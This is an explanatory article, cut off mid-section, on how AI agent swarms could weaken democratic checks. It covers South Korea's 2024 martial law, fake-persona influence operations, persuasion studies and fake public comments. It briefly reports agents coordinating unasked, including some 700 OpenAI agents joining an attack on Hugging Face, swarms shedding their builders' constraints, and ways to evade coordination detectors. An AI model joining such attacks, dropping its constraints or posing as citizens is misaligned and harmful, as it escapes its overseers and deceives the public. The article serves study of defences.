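# AI agent swarms and democratic checks and balances

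## What AI swarms are, and how democracies rely on people who can refuse

Checks and balances keep any one person or office in a democracy from governing alone. Courts can strike down an order, a legislature can overturn a decree, officials can decline to act, and voters can remove a government. An AI swarm is a group of AI programs that work together on a shared goal with little human direction. Since the mid-2020s, researchers in computing, psychology and law have argued that such swarms could weaken these checks. Their argument depends on how swarms work and on how much of ordinary government relies on people who can refuse.

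### From one agent to a swarm

An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps with little human direction between them, whereas a chatbot answers a question and stops. At each step, the agent acts through a tool, such as a web browser, a code editor or an email account, and uses the result to choose its next action. Most current agents are built around a large language model, the same kind of system that runs a chatbot, with ordinary software providing memory and access to tools.

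An AI swarm is many such agents that share information and divide work towards a common goal, which can be good or bad. CBS News, in *What is an "AI swarm"*, gives the example of a hospital whose agents fetch patient records and coordinate admissions. A person or one of the agents might split the goal into smaller tasks and put them on a list that every agent can read. Each agent would mark a task as taken, then write its results, including failures, to a shared file or message board. Agents that started later would read those notes first to avoid repeating the failures. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, told CBS News that a swarm "changes approach when a door turns out to be locked". For example, if the records system rejected a request, one agent would log the error, another would try a different route, and once a route worked the rest would copy it.

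Older botnets could not do that. A political botnet is a set of social media accounts under common control that repeat one script. The operator writes a message and a schedule, and the accounts post it and like each other's posts until the platform's ranking algorithm promotes it. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025), a policy article by 22 researchers, uses as its main example the 2016 Twitter operation of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation with human staff. One percent of users saw 70 percent of its content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. (According to the article, the agency also wanted to spread distrust, so the null result doesn't settle whether it failed.) Human labour limited how many accounts such an operation could run and how often it could revise its message. The repetition also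 exposed the accounts, since detectors look for accounts that behave too much alike to be independent.

Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious AI swarm as a group of AI agents that keep persistent identities and memory, coordinate towards shared objectives while varying tone and content, adapt in real time to engagement and human replies, need minimal human oversight, and can operate across several platforms. Unlike a botnet that posts one sentence from a thousand accounts, a swarm would use a thousand personas, or invented online identities, each with its own history and manner of speaking, and would drop the lines that drew no response. Much of this is projection, because the article combines capabilities that other researchers have shown separately and does not measure a working swarm. Its claims about harms to democracy are conditional.

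Some swarms have a single operator who sets the goal for thousands of personas, so someone can be held responsible, even if they are hard to trace. But agents can also coordinate when nobody has asked them to. In July 2026, about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. The distinction is not always clear. Schroeder and colleagues describe agents that adapt locally and synchronise with a central node only occasionally, and they suggest that a group left running long enough might develop its own norms and abandon the constraints its builders gave it. People defending an election or a court may therefore face swarms that someone is using as a tool, as well as swarms that endanger everyone, including the person who started them.

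### Formal checks and the people behind them

A formal check is a power written into law that lets one institution stop or review another's actions, for example through a court ruling or a legislative vote. A human check is the limit a leader faces because orders pass through people who can refuse, delay or disclose them, or resign.

Economists and political scientists call the person who assigns a task the principal and the person who carries it out the agent. This use of "agent" is much older than AI and covers any subordinate, from a minister to a filing clerk. The principal and the agent may want different things and know different things. Management textbooks usually treat these differences as a problem, because the agent may shirk or hide what he knows. In government, the same differences can be a check on power, because a colonel who fears prosecution, has read the constitution, or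 simply doesn't want to fire on a crowd may refuse to carry out a president's illegal plan.

Formal checks also depend on people. A statute or a judgment has no effect until somebody serves the warrant, releases the money or stands the troops down. People can withhold cooperation from a court as well as from a president, as happened in South Korea in January 2025. Investigators holding a court warrant went to arrest Yoon Suk Yeol, the president whom parliament had impeached a month earlier for declaring martial law, and Yoon mobilised his security service and the police to block access to his residence. The guards' loyalty to him delayed the arrest, even though the warrants were valid, as the Seoul High Court later confirmed, according to The Korea Herald's *Yoon Suk Yeol's sentence rises to 7 years in prison on appeal*. Investigators had him under arrest by 19 January, and the Supreme Court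 upheld the seven-year sentence in July 2026, as ABC News' *S. Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026) records.

The same case raised the question of when an official may refuse an order. Prosecutors said that Yoon had ordered a press secretary to draft false guidance defending martial law. The trial court acquitted him on that count, reasoning that presidential secretaries must do their jobs even when an instruction rests on false information. The High Court convicted him, holding that officials have a legal duty to act lawfully and in the public interest and need not follow unlawful or unjust instructions. The two courts disagreed even with time to deliberate, and the decision is harder for a soldier who must respond to an order over the phone.

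### South Korea's martial law, December 2024

Yoon declared martial law at 22:27 on 3 December 2024, during a long conflict with an opposition that controlled the National Assembly, the country's parliament. The Martial Law Act already required a president to lift martial law without delay once the Assembly asked, as JURIST's *South Korea president lifts martial law following unanimous parliamentary opposition* (2024) explains. The request needed a majority of the Assembly's 300 members, so the outcome depended on whether enough of them could reach the chamber and vote before soldiers removed them.

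The Constitutional Court described Yoon's orders in its impeachment ruling of 4 April 2025, which is available in unofficial translation in Korea Pro's *Full text* (2025). Yoon had the defence minister send troops to the Assembly. Some arrived by helicopter, and some broke windows to get in. He told the Army Special Warfare Command and others to "break down the doors and drag out the people inside" before the Assembly had enough members to vote. He phoned the national police chief six times, and the police sealed the grounds, so some members climbed the walls and others never got in. The defence minister wanted 14 people located for possible arrest, including the Speaker and party leaders. Soldiers also went to the National Election Commission, where they took the phones of the staff on duty and recorded the computer systems.

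Part of this rests on disputed testimony. Kim Yong-hyun, the defence minister, told the court he had ordered commanders to bring out "yowon" (commandos), not "euiwon" (lawmakers). Kwak Jong-geun, who led the Special Warfare Command, called that false and said the president had personally given him the order over a secure phone (The Korea Times, 2025). The court's findings follow Kwak's version.

Some of the people who received these orders slowed them down. The helicopters needed clearance to cross Seoul's airspace, and Colonel Kim Moon-sang refused it at 22:46 because the people asking would not explain clearly what the flight was for, which his job required him to ask. He refused three times. *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) puts the resulting delay at 40 minutes; the helicopters reached the Assembly at 23:40. Kwak received the order to drag lawmakers out and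 did not pass it on. "I knew it would be considered insubordination," he said, as quoted in OPB's *After trying to impose martial law, South Korea's president faces an impeachment* (2024).

Military lawyers objected too. Won, a law professor at Seoul National University, recounts that the legal director of the Defense Counterintelligence Command and all six of her colleagues opposed a plan to seize the election commission's servers, arguing that a search needs a specific criminal allegation. At the Army's 1st Corps, another legal director advised that the order to set up a joint police and military situation room was illegal, and the corps sent no troops. Yoon also called Hong Jang-won, deputy chief of the intelligence service, and told him to help with the arrests, but Hong did not.

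Many people did comply, however. Other army corps sent troops, and soldiers entered the election commission despite what the lawyers had said. Cho Ji-ho, the police chief, complied only in part. According to Won, he declined to arrest lawmakers or track down the people on the list, but he did send police to the Assembly, and a court later convicted him of playing a key part in the insurrection. He was sentenced to 12 years and the head of the Seoul police to 10, Koo reported for the broadcaster KBS in *Yoon Sentenced to Life in Prison for Spearheading Insurrection*.

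Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the Capital Defense Command, who made the best-known refusal of the night, is now on trial. He told troops not to cross Seogang Bridge, which leads to the island where the Assembly stands, and was decorated for it. One special prosecutor judged that he had responded passively or refused, and brought no case. A second indicted him on 19 August 2026 for deploying troops to blockade the Assembly, as The Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge* reports. That prosecutor alleges that Cho had already sent other soldiers over the Assembly's wall, and suspects that he changed his attitude only after the vote had passed. Cho's side maintains that he was told to drag out lawmakers at about 12:43 a.m., saw then that the situation was illegal and urged his commander to reconsider, according to Herald Business' *Was 'Suhoshin TF' organized in advance for martial law?*.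 He denied every charge at the first hearing on 12 November 2026, which OhmyNews' *'내란 가담 안했다'는 조성현에게 재판장이 건넨 질문* covered. His lawyers argued that he could not tell what was unlawful about the earlier order to control access to the Assembly when it arrived. The presiding judge asked why, in that case, he thought citizens were blocking the doors. If the prosecutor is right, Cho waited to see who would win before he refused, though the other refusals that night don't depend on his.

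Meanwhile, lawmakers pushed past police and soldiers to get inside, and parliamentary staff barricaded the chamber, DW reported. At 1:02 a.m., two hours and 35 minutes after the declaration, all 190 members present voted to end martial law. The cabinet formally lifted it about three and a half hours later, at around 4:30 a.m., according to Mukherji and Park. Asia News Network's *Former South Korean president Yoon considered 2nd martial law declaration* reports that a military officer named Oh later testified to hearing Yoon tell a commander by phone to keep trying to enter the building even if the motion passed. According to Oh, Yoon also said he could declare martial law two or three more times. If Oh heard correctly, Yoon did not consider the vote final, and its force in those hours depended on what soldiers and ministers did.

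Yoon argued before the Constitutional Court that martial law had been so brief that it did no harm. All eight justices voted to remove him. Hong summarises the 114-page decision, which addresses each of his objections, in *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading*. The court said that the National Assembly could vote quickly to lift martial law only because of "public resistance and the passive execution of duties by the military and police", and that this did not make Yoon's violations less serious.

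That sentence is about as close as a court is likely to come to recognising a human check, but the justices did not say how much credit belonged to the crowd and how much to the soldiers, and nobody can know what would have happened without the 40-minute delay. "Passive" could describe people who were confused or afraid of prosecution as well as people acting on conscience. I doubt these motives can be separated, and they may not need to be here, because whatever their reasons, these people were able to act slowly. One failed attempt also doesn't show that human checks usually hold. Won herself points out that the worst atrocities have often happened because people further down the chain carried out their orders.

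A district court sentenced Yoon to life imprisonment in February 2026 for leading an insurrection. It held that "the core of this case lies in sending the military to the National Assembly", as translated in The Dong-Ilbo's *Former President Yoon gets life for insurrection* (2026). Yoon says he meant only to warn the opposition. The appeal court will rule on 26 January 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026).

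### Two ways a swarm could weaken checks

AI swarms could undermine these checks from outside government by posing as the public. Legislators, agencies and, to some extent, soldiers respond to what citizens seem to want. Troops could see that the crowd outside the Assembly that night was made up of real people, and had to treat them that way. Online, one operator with enough personas could manufacture synthetic consensus, the false appearance that many independent people agree, or flood an agency's public inbox with letters from citizens who do not exist. The formal checks would remain in place, but the officials who operate them would be responding to fabricated public opinion.

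AI agents could also replace the officials. If agents had staffed the airspace desk in Seoul, passed orders down the army's chain of command and searched for the 14 people on the list, whether they complied without delay would have depended on how a developer had built them and whose instructions they put first. An agent set up to approve any request from the president's office would have cleared the helicopters at 22:46.

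## Swarms of fake citizens and manufactured consensus

People judge what is true, and what is safe to say, partly by what others around them seem to think. A swarm could impersonate those others. This is the main concern Schroeder and colleagues raise in their article, which *Science* published on 22 January 2026. Their argument is based on evidence from exposed operations, elections and laboratory studies. Most of that evidence shows small effects so far, but little of it comes from the kind of swarm they describe.

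### What the personas could do

The article lists five capabilities, including the loose coordination described earlier, which makes a swarm hard to trace. Agents can also map who follows whom, pick out the communities most likely to listen, and join them with appeals written the way members talk. Filippo Menczer, one of the 22 co-authors, had already simulated this tactic with simpler bots in a 2024 paper with Truong, Lou and Flammini. In the simulation, infiltrating a community did more than any other tactic to make low-quality posts go viral, and targeting influential people weakened the effect.

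Personas with realistic photographs, current slang and irregular posting hours could get past detectors that look for copied text. Agents could also improve their messages by posting two versions to similar groups, keeping the one that drew more replies, and repeating the test. Schroeder and colleagues think a swarm might run millions of such tests. Because agents can run around the clock for years, a persona could spend months posting in a gardening group before it mentioned an election. By then, the other members would know it and might trust it.

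### How 30 accounts can look like a majority

Suppose a town's online forum has 1,000 members, of whom 400 favour closing a street to cars and 600 oppose it. An operator adds 300 fake members who all favour the closure. Support then appears to have risen from 40 to 54 percent (700 of 1,300 members), although no real person has changed their mind.

Most forums would take fewer personas to capture than that, because most members read and never post. If only 100 members post, in the same proportions, 40 favour the closure and 60 oppose it. Adding thirty personas produces 70 supporters out of 130, which is again 54 percent. To create a majority, the operator needs one more persona than the number by which opponents who post outnumber supporters who post. That is 201 personas if everyone posts and 21 if 100 people do. In a forum where 51 posters oppose the measure and 49 support it, three personas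 are enough.

If the town then held a secret ballot of real members, the closure would still lose by 600 to 400. Synthetic consensus has a political effect only if it changes what real people do. Some members might switch sides because they think most of their neighbours have. Opponents might stop posting because they think they are alone, which makes the false majority larger. If 20 of the 60 go quiet, apparent support rises from 54 to 64 percent with no new personas. A councillor might also read the forum to find out what the town wants.

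Schroeder and colleagues add that a crowd's average estimate can beat an expert's guess, but only if people judge independently, so that their errors point in different directions and tend to cancel. Thirty personas under one operator contribute a single judgment 30 times, and readers who take them for 30 people will give it far too much weight. The same operator could place personas in both conservative and progressive communities, so that the measure seems to have support from both sides.

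### Harassment, planted text and distrust

A swarm could also drive people out of public life. Thousands of personas could send a journalist or a politician abuse written specifically for her and adjust it to her replies. She might quit before a monitoring team established that the accounts were fake. The swarm wouldn't have to convince anyone of anything. In Associated Press' *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X* (2026), Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, said that Spamouflage, a long-running network of accounts with likely links to China, is "famously bad at mimicking real Americans" but has had more success attacking members of the Chinese diaspora and suppressing what they say.

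Some operators seem to write for machines. The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network copies articles across hundreds of websites that are awkward to use and have few human visitors. Schroeder and colleagues infer that its main audience is the software that collects text for training language models. If enough of the text gets into the training data, a later model may repeat the claims as fact. False claims may reach AI tools faster through web search. On 20 October 2026, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, of misconduct. On 2 November, Jessica Brandt reported in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools had repeated falsehoods from the video. The tools presumably found the claims by searching the web, since two weeks is very little time to retrain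 and release a model.

The remaining harm comes from people learning that swarms exist. Readers who suspect that half the accounts in a discussion are fake may stop believing the rest, or move to private groups. Platforms and users may fall back on follower counts and verification badges, which favour celebrities and politicians over ordinary citizens. Some operators might therefore welcome being exposed. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that, at the extreme, coordinated campaigns to cast doubt on courts or electoral commissions could make a postponed election seem acceptable.

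### Operations that investigators have exposed

On 9 July 2024 the US Justice Department announced that it had seized two web domains and searched 968 X accounts that Russian operators used to spread propaganda. Many of the accounts purported to belong to Americans. The operators used software called Meliorator, which generated personas in bulk and could post and like on their behalf, while people directed the overall operation. The department attributed the software to a team under an editor at RT, the Russian state broadcaster. X suspended the accounts. The department published no estimate of how many people had read or believed the posts.

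Internal documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company with ties to the state, suggest something closer to a swarm. In August 2025 Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University published their analysis of about 400 pages of these documents. The pages describe a system that collects social media data, profiles individuals, and uses a language model to produce content for personas that adapt to their targets. They include files on 117 members of the US Congress. Goldstein and Benson linked the company's work to campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan. However, the documents are better evidence of what GoLaxy meant to sell than of what it achieved, and they contain no independent measure of effect. GoLaxy denied the account.

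More is known about operators who used ChatGPT, because OpenAI can read what they typed. Its report *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, covers a Russian campaign in Latin America and an Iranian one aimed mainly at opinion on the war between the United States and Iran.

The Russians ran a fake think tank, the Social Research Center, through an invented woman named Mia Clark. According to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), local people conducted interviews and wrote reports for it in good faith, without knowing who employed them, and much of what it published was apparently their original research. The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write up their work for their superiors. They also claimed to have impersonated an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about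 Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. A Peruvian outlet confirmed one event. A Polish news report about it then led a member of the European Parliament to suggest an entry ban on Bandera's admirers, according to WXXI News' *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

OpenAI rated the Russian campaign five on a six-level scale of how far an operation reaches beyond its own accounts, the highest rating it had given. The rating warrants some caution because, as CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed* notes, the operators also asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for, and OpenAI could not corroborate all their claims.

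The Iranian campaign relied more on AI. Its operators invented seven journalists, used ChatGPT to polish articles and write pitch emails to editors, and placed almost 100 pieces in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. They also generated political comments in batches, the closest either campaign came to a swarm of fake citizens. Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns* reports that the comments drew little engagement and that the operators' internal reports seem to have inflated the results. On the same six-level scale, the articles were rated four and the social media activity two, if the figures in CoinGape's *OpenAI Bans Russia and Iran-Linked Accounts Over Secret Influence Operations* are correct.

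Other cases from 2026 look similar. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* describes accounts of Chinese origin that tried to stir up opposition to American data centres. The company found no evidence that their posts spread meaningfully beyond the network. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*, a Russian operation that promoted an institute with a pro-Russian "sovereignty index" reached the low end of level three, and most of its posts got few views. The institute disputes press coverage of the case.

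In all of these cases, the operators did best when they borrowed a real institution's credibility and worst when their accounts posed as ordinary people. This is evidence against the fear of swarms, but OpenAI sees only the operators who use its products. A competent team running a downloaded model on its own computers would not appear in the company's reports.

### The American midterms of November 2026

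Officials and researchers had expected foreign governments to use AI heavily in the midterm elections on 3 November 2026. Of the several firms watching for it, the social media monitoring company Cyabra provided the most detailed figures. It examined about 274,000 posts and 168,000 accounts in six campaigns across five states between 31 August and 19 October, and classified some 19,300 accounts as fake or coordinated. Roughly one post in nine showed signs of inauthentic activity, and in the Georgia governor's race bots wrote one in four replies to the candidates' posts, according to UA.News' *2026 U.S. Elections*, which relays a New York Times report.

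Hardly anyone seems to have read the fake accounts' posts. Cyabra said that real users accounted for 99.8 percent of views on X, which presumably means that posts from fake accounts drew the other 0.2 percent. It found no evidence that the accounts changed votes, and it could not establish who ran them or how much AI they used. A Cyabra vice-president said that people operated some of the profiles and posed as voters' neighbours, so the figure of 19,300 is not a count of AI agents.

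The Russian operation Doppelgänger used more than 50 fake accounts, over 150,000 posts on X and upwards of 1,000 bots in early October to target the United States, Israel and the coming French elections. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* takes these figures from the security firm Alethea. It also reports that Graphika, which analyses social networks, found three China-linked groups on X that drew attention mostly from their own circles. X said in October that it had suspended more than 13,000 accounts with suspected links to China, Russia and Iran, but Yang points out in *X Suspends 13,000 Accounts Linked To China, Russia And Iran* that the company released no detailed evidence. Nobody outside X can tell how many of these accounts used AI or had any readers.

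On the day the Talarico video appeared, Russian operators known to researchers as Storm-1516 posted two false videos about a Democratic Senate candidate, evidently part of the same incident, from a month-old account with few followers. Fifteen accounts that Linvill identified as bots shared the post at once. About 12 hours later, three accounts with large followings posted one of the videos, and it reached roughly 857,000 views within a day, according to KPBS's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026). The bots were a small part of the operation. Linvill said that Russian operators pay influencers the way a shoe company does, and one of the three accounts had advertised for paid partnerships. Talarico won his race.

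Campaigns also spent at least $187 million on openly sponsored advertisements made with AI, up from about $50,000 in 2024. KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reports that more than 90 percent of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost. This shows that cheap production doesn't guarantee persuasion, but it is poor evidence about covert personas, because voters knew these were advertisements and many of the ads looked absurd.

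On election day, thousands of accounts spread rumours that power cuts and machine errors were deliberate. The rumours lost much of their force after President Trump said he was "absolutely willing" to accept the results, according to Open Measures' *After the Vote*. He later posted doubts about voting machines himself, but those did not catch on widely either. No evidence links these accounts to AI agents. But the episode suggests that whether coordinated doubt discredits an election may depend less on the number of accounts claiming fraud than on whether the losing side's leader takes up the claim.

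These results do not rule out small, undetected or gradual effects. Democrats won by such a wide margin that an operation that moved half a percent of voters would not be visible in the result. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told CNA that some operations may come to light much later or never, partly because their targets have reasons to keep quiet. Saifuddin Ahmed of Nanyang Technological University thought the larger danger was a slow loss of trust in institutions, which election results do not measure.

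### What experiments have found

Two kinds of experiment address parts of the argument that field evidence cannot. In one, language model agents run a campaign on a simulated platform. In the other, researchers measure how well an AI persuades real people.

*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated social network of a few dozen agents. Some acted as ordinary users, and the rest were operators promoting a shared campaign. The researchers varied how organised the operators were. In the least organised condition, operators knew only their common goal. In another, they also knew which accounts were their teammates, and in the most organised, they met to discuss strategy and voted on it. More organised operators boosted each other's posts closer together in time and wrote more similar messages. Telling operators who their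 teammates were produced almost as much coordination as the meetings and votes did.

So an operator may need to give very little direction, which supports what Schroeder and colleagues say about the cost of running a swarm. But the same result weakens their argument about detection, because detectors search for synchronised posts with similar wording, and these agents, which had no instructions to hide, drifted towards posting that way. The simulation also cannot show whether a swarm would persuade people, because its audience was made up of language models.

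Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested persuasion on real people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The human persuaders ranged from random online workers to debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, were paid to research them for about eight hours, and could win up to £1,000.

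| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in agreement compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The coaching let 43 returning debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. The coaching narrowed the gap between the debaters and the AI but did not close it. In a separate test, AI raised more than three times as much in real donations to Save the Children as professional fundraisers did.

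Hackenburg and colleagues favour volume as the explanation. Debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took a minute and a half. The AI wrote 294 words almost instantly and made more factual claims. When the researchers shortened the AI's replies to about 51 words and slowed them to about 92 seconds, its lead over the coached debaters vanished.

That constraint matters for a covert swarm, because a persona that answered with 300 words in under a second would obviously be a bot. To avoid suspicion, an operator would have to give up most of the AI's advantage. Each persona would still be about as persuasive as a coached elite debater, and the operator could run thousands of them. Getting anyone to talk to them would be harder. Hackenburg's participants had agreed to a conversation and stayed for it, whereas most people scroll past a stranger's post.

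### Weak messages and strong norms

Felix Simon and Sacha Altay base the sceptical case on that problem in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), a paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. People already have far more to read than they have time for, so extra false content mostly competes with other content for the same attention. Only a minority consume a lot of misinformation, and they tend to seek it out because it fits what they believe. Political persuasion is hard for everyone, since voters have settled loyalties and hear from the other side too. Making falsehoods cheaper to produce or better written removes none of these limits. Simon and Altay wrote before the midterms, and the Cyabra and Graphika findings are close to what they would have predicted.

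Schroeder and colleagues reply that swarms can work without persuading anyone by argument. Citizens adjust their opinions more to what their peers seem to think than to evidence, and a swarm changes the apparent distribution of opinion even if each post is forgettable. A study that tests one message or one fake account at a time would miss this effect.

Their article cites an experiment by Centola, Becker, Brackbill and Baronchelli (2018) on how minorities change a group's habits. The researchers had groups of 20 to 30 people agree on a name for a face in a photograph, and paid them when they matched a partner. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers added confederates who insisted on a different one. When the confederates made up about a quarter of the group, the rest tended to switch. The 30 personas in the forum example are 23 percent of the apparent posters, which is close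 to that threshold. But the participants in the experiment had no reason to care which name won. A shopkeeper who thinks a road closure will ruin her business has a reason to hold out, so a swarm would probably need to be larger to change her mind, if it could at all.

The reply also assumes that people see the personas. People can't mistake the personas' posts for public opinion if they never see them, and X mostly didn't show them to users in the autumn of 2026. Synthetic consensus is therefore less promising in a national election than in a small forum, since every member of a group with 100 active posters may well read all of them. The replies under a candidate's posts in Georgia are an intermediate case. A quarter of the replies came from bots, and although few voters may have read them, the candidate's staff probably did. Monitoring firms concentrate on large platforms and close races,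 so they would probably miss a swarm in a parents' group or a party's local branch. Saifuddin also worries about private messaging apps, where researchers can see very little.

None of the networks that investigators have caught clearly fits the full definition of a malicious swarm, so their weak results show how older methods perform with some AI added. Nobody has yet shown a swarm shifting a real community's opinion. The argument that one could is based on a simulation with no human participants, conversations that did not involve a swarm, and a naming game unrelated to politics.

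### Remedies and what they would cost

Schroeder and colleagues aim to make swarms expensive to run and likely to be discovered, though they do not expect to stop every one. They would start by requiring platforms to scan continuously for coordination that is statistically unlikely among independent people. Suppose two accounts each post once a day at a random minute. The chance that they post in the same minute on three given days is about one in three billion, so two accounts that do this probably have the same operator. Platforms would be checking behaviour, so no official would have to decide whether a post is true.

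But real people's posts can also look coordinated. A televised debate sends thousands of people online in the same minute, and genuine protest movements share slogans and timing on purpose. An operator can make a swarm's coordination harder to spot by adding random delays and varying the wording. The article acknowledges that attackers could also train swarms to imitate real grassroots movements. Detectors would then have to become more sensitive, and would wrongly flag more real movements.

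The share of flags that are wrong depends heavily on how common fake accounts are. Suppose, for illustration, that a detector catches 90 percent of fake accounts, wrongly flags 2 percent of real ones, and scans 168,000 accounts, as many as Cyabra examined. If 19,300 are fake, it flags about 17,400 of them along with 3,000 real people, so about one flag in seven is wrong. If only 1,680 are fake, it flags about 1,500 of them and 3,300 real people, so about two flags in three are wrong. Any imperfect detector has this problem. Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to disclose promptly when they flag an account and to have a process for correcting mistakes. Publicly labelling a real citizen a bot could still do lasting damage before the label is corrected, and a swarm could file false reports to get its opponents labelled.

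They also propose optional "AI shields", which would let users hide or down-rank posts that score high for swarm activity. With much more hesitation, they propose defensive agents that post labelled counter-messages. They call this perhaps their most perilous measure, because a government could use the same agents to suppress dissent or promote itself.

Proof of personhood makes it harder for one person to open many accounts. An issuer checks once that someone is a real and distinct person and gives her a cryptographic credential. A website can then confirm that the credential is valid and has not been used there before, without learning her name. The operator in the forum example would need 30 people's credentials instead of 30 email addresses. Schroeder and colleagues see stronger provenance, meaning reliable signals of who or what stands behind an account, as one of the most promising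 ways to make manipulation harder. They favour verified but anonymous posting, with repeat checks to limit hijacked accounts.

Personhood checks would mainly burden people who already have the most to fear. Millions of internet users have no official identification, and biometric checks create records that a thief or a government could misuse. Dissidents and whistleblowers may not trust an issuer's promise of anonymity, particularly if the issuer answers to the state they are criticising. The checks would also have done little against the operations that reached the most people in 2026. The staff of the Social Research Center were real people, and as far as anyone knows, the influencers who spread the Storm-1516 video were too. A real person can also verify an account and hand it to an agent.

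Schroeder and colleagues envision an AI Influence Observatory, a network of universities, charities and international bodies that would address the shortage of evidence by standardising data, giving vetted researchers access and publishing verified incident reports. The midterms showed the need for one. X announced 13,000 suspensions without evidence, OpenAI withheld the number of accounts it had banned, and the federal government had cut back its election protection teams the year before. An observatory would still depend on data from platforms, which would presumably be reluctant to publish how much of their traffic is fake. Governments would also have a motive to influence its findings, because regulators could use its reports to justify sanctions.

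The measures against paid engagement fit the evidence best. Private sellers offer everything from fake likes to complete influence campaigns at low prices, and the Iranian operation looked to OpenAI like the work of a hired contractor. Schroeder and colleagues would deny advertising revenue to content that swarms spread, make platforms discount synthetic engagement when they rank posts and share income, and require audited figures on bot traffic. Platforms that refused could lose access to app stores and advertising markets. Such rules would catch fake accounts run by people as well as AI agents, and would require far less surveillance of ordinary users. They would not stop a state that pays for its own operation without seeking revenue, and undisclosed payments to influencers would need a separate rule. Schroeder and colleagues also want the safeguards to cover parties, campaigns and officeholders,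 who are among the most prolific sources of misleading content in many countries and would have to vote for the rules.

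## Machine-written comments, letters and petitions sent to government

Government staff have to read the messages they receive, which makes a government inbox more like a small forum than like X. In the United States, most federal agencies must publish a proposed rule and invite public comments before they adopt it. According to LDAD's *Public Commenting Tips* (2026), a guide for citizens, the agency must address timely comments when it issues the final rule, and opponents can rely on those comments if they challenge the rule in court. Legislators read letters and emails from constituents. In some places a petition can put a question on the ballot, and a records request requires an office to search its files.

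All of these channels relied on writing taking effort. Someone who spends an evening writing about a gun bill probably cares about it. Kreps and Kriner (2023) explain in *How AI Threatens Democracy* that legislators have most reason to respond to people with strong views on an issue, and that letters have long helped legislators find those people.

The effort of writing to government also kept the number of submissions down. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, calls this effort an implicit filter that holds submissions to what staff can read. Determined people could defeat the filter without AI. After the 2020 election, activists sent local offices so many coordinated records requests that Maricopa County in Arizona had to divert staff from running elections to finding documents.

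*How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026) found that regulations.gov, the main federal comment website, published an average of 46,000 comments a year on proposed rules from 2000 to 2007, 279,000 from 2008 to 2015, and 1.52 million from 2016 to 2025. A few rules that attract organised campaigns account for much of the total. The rise began long before chatbots, so it does not measure AI use.

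### The net neutrality comments of 2017

The largest known comment fraud took place in 2017, five years before ChatGPT, when the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules. Those rules barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging companies more for faster delivery. The FCC received more than 22 million comments, and New York's attorney general, Letitia James, concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel, 2021).

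Broadband for America, an industry group, spent $4.2 million on a campaign that generated more than 8.5 million of the fake comments, according to The Republic's *NY AG*. James said that marketing companies had lured people to their websites with free offers, taken their identities and fabricated responses in their names. Three of the marketing companies agreed to pay $4.4 million, but her office found no evidence that the broadband companies directly knew of the fraud, according to Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*. GovTech's *How many 2017 public comments on net neutrality were fake?* attributes another 7.7 million to a 19-year-old college student who supported net neutrality and used a script. The two batches took opposite sides and were similar in size, and the FCC repealed the rules that year, so the case is weak evidence on whether fake comments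 can change a decision.

The fraud was easy to spot. Only 6 percent of the comments were unique, and seven texts made up 38 percent of the total, or about eight million submissions. In *AIs and Fake Comments*, Schneier (2021) wrote that investigators had caught the scheme because it was crude, and warned that AI could write millions of comments that looked genuine.

### An experiment on state legislators

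In 2020, Kreps and Kriner tested whether machine-written letters could pass as real ones, an experiment they describe in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. Students wrote left-leaning and right-leaning letters on six issues, and GPT-3, then OpenAI's best language model, produced new letters from those samples. A program sent 32,398 emails, alternating between human and machine letters, to about 7,200 state legislators. The researchers compared how often each kind got a reply, reasoning that a busy office would ignore a message that was obviously machine-written.

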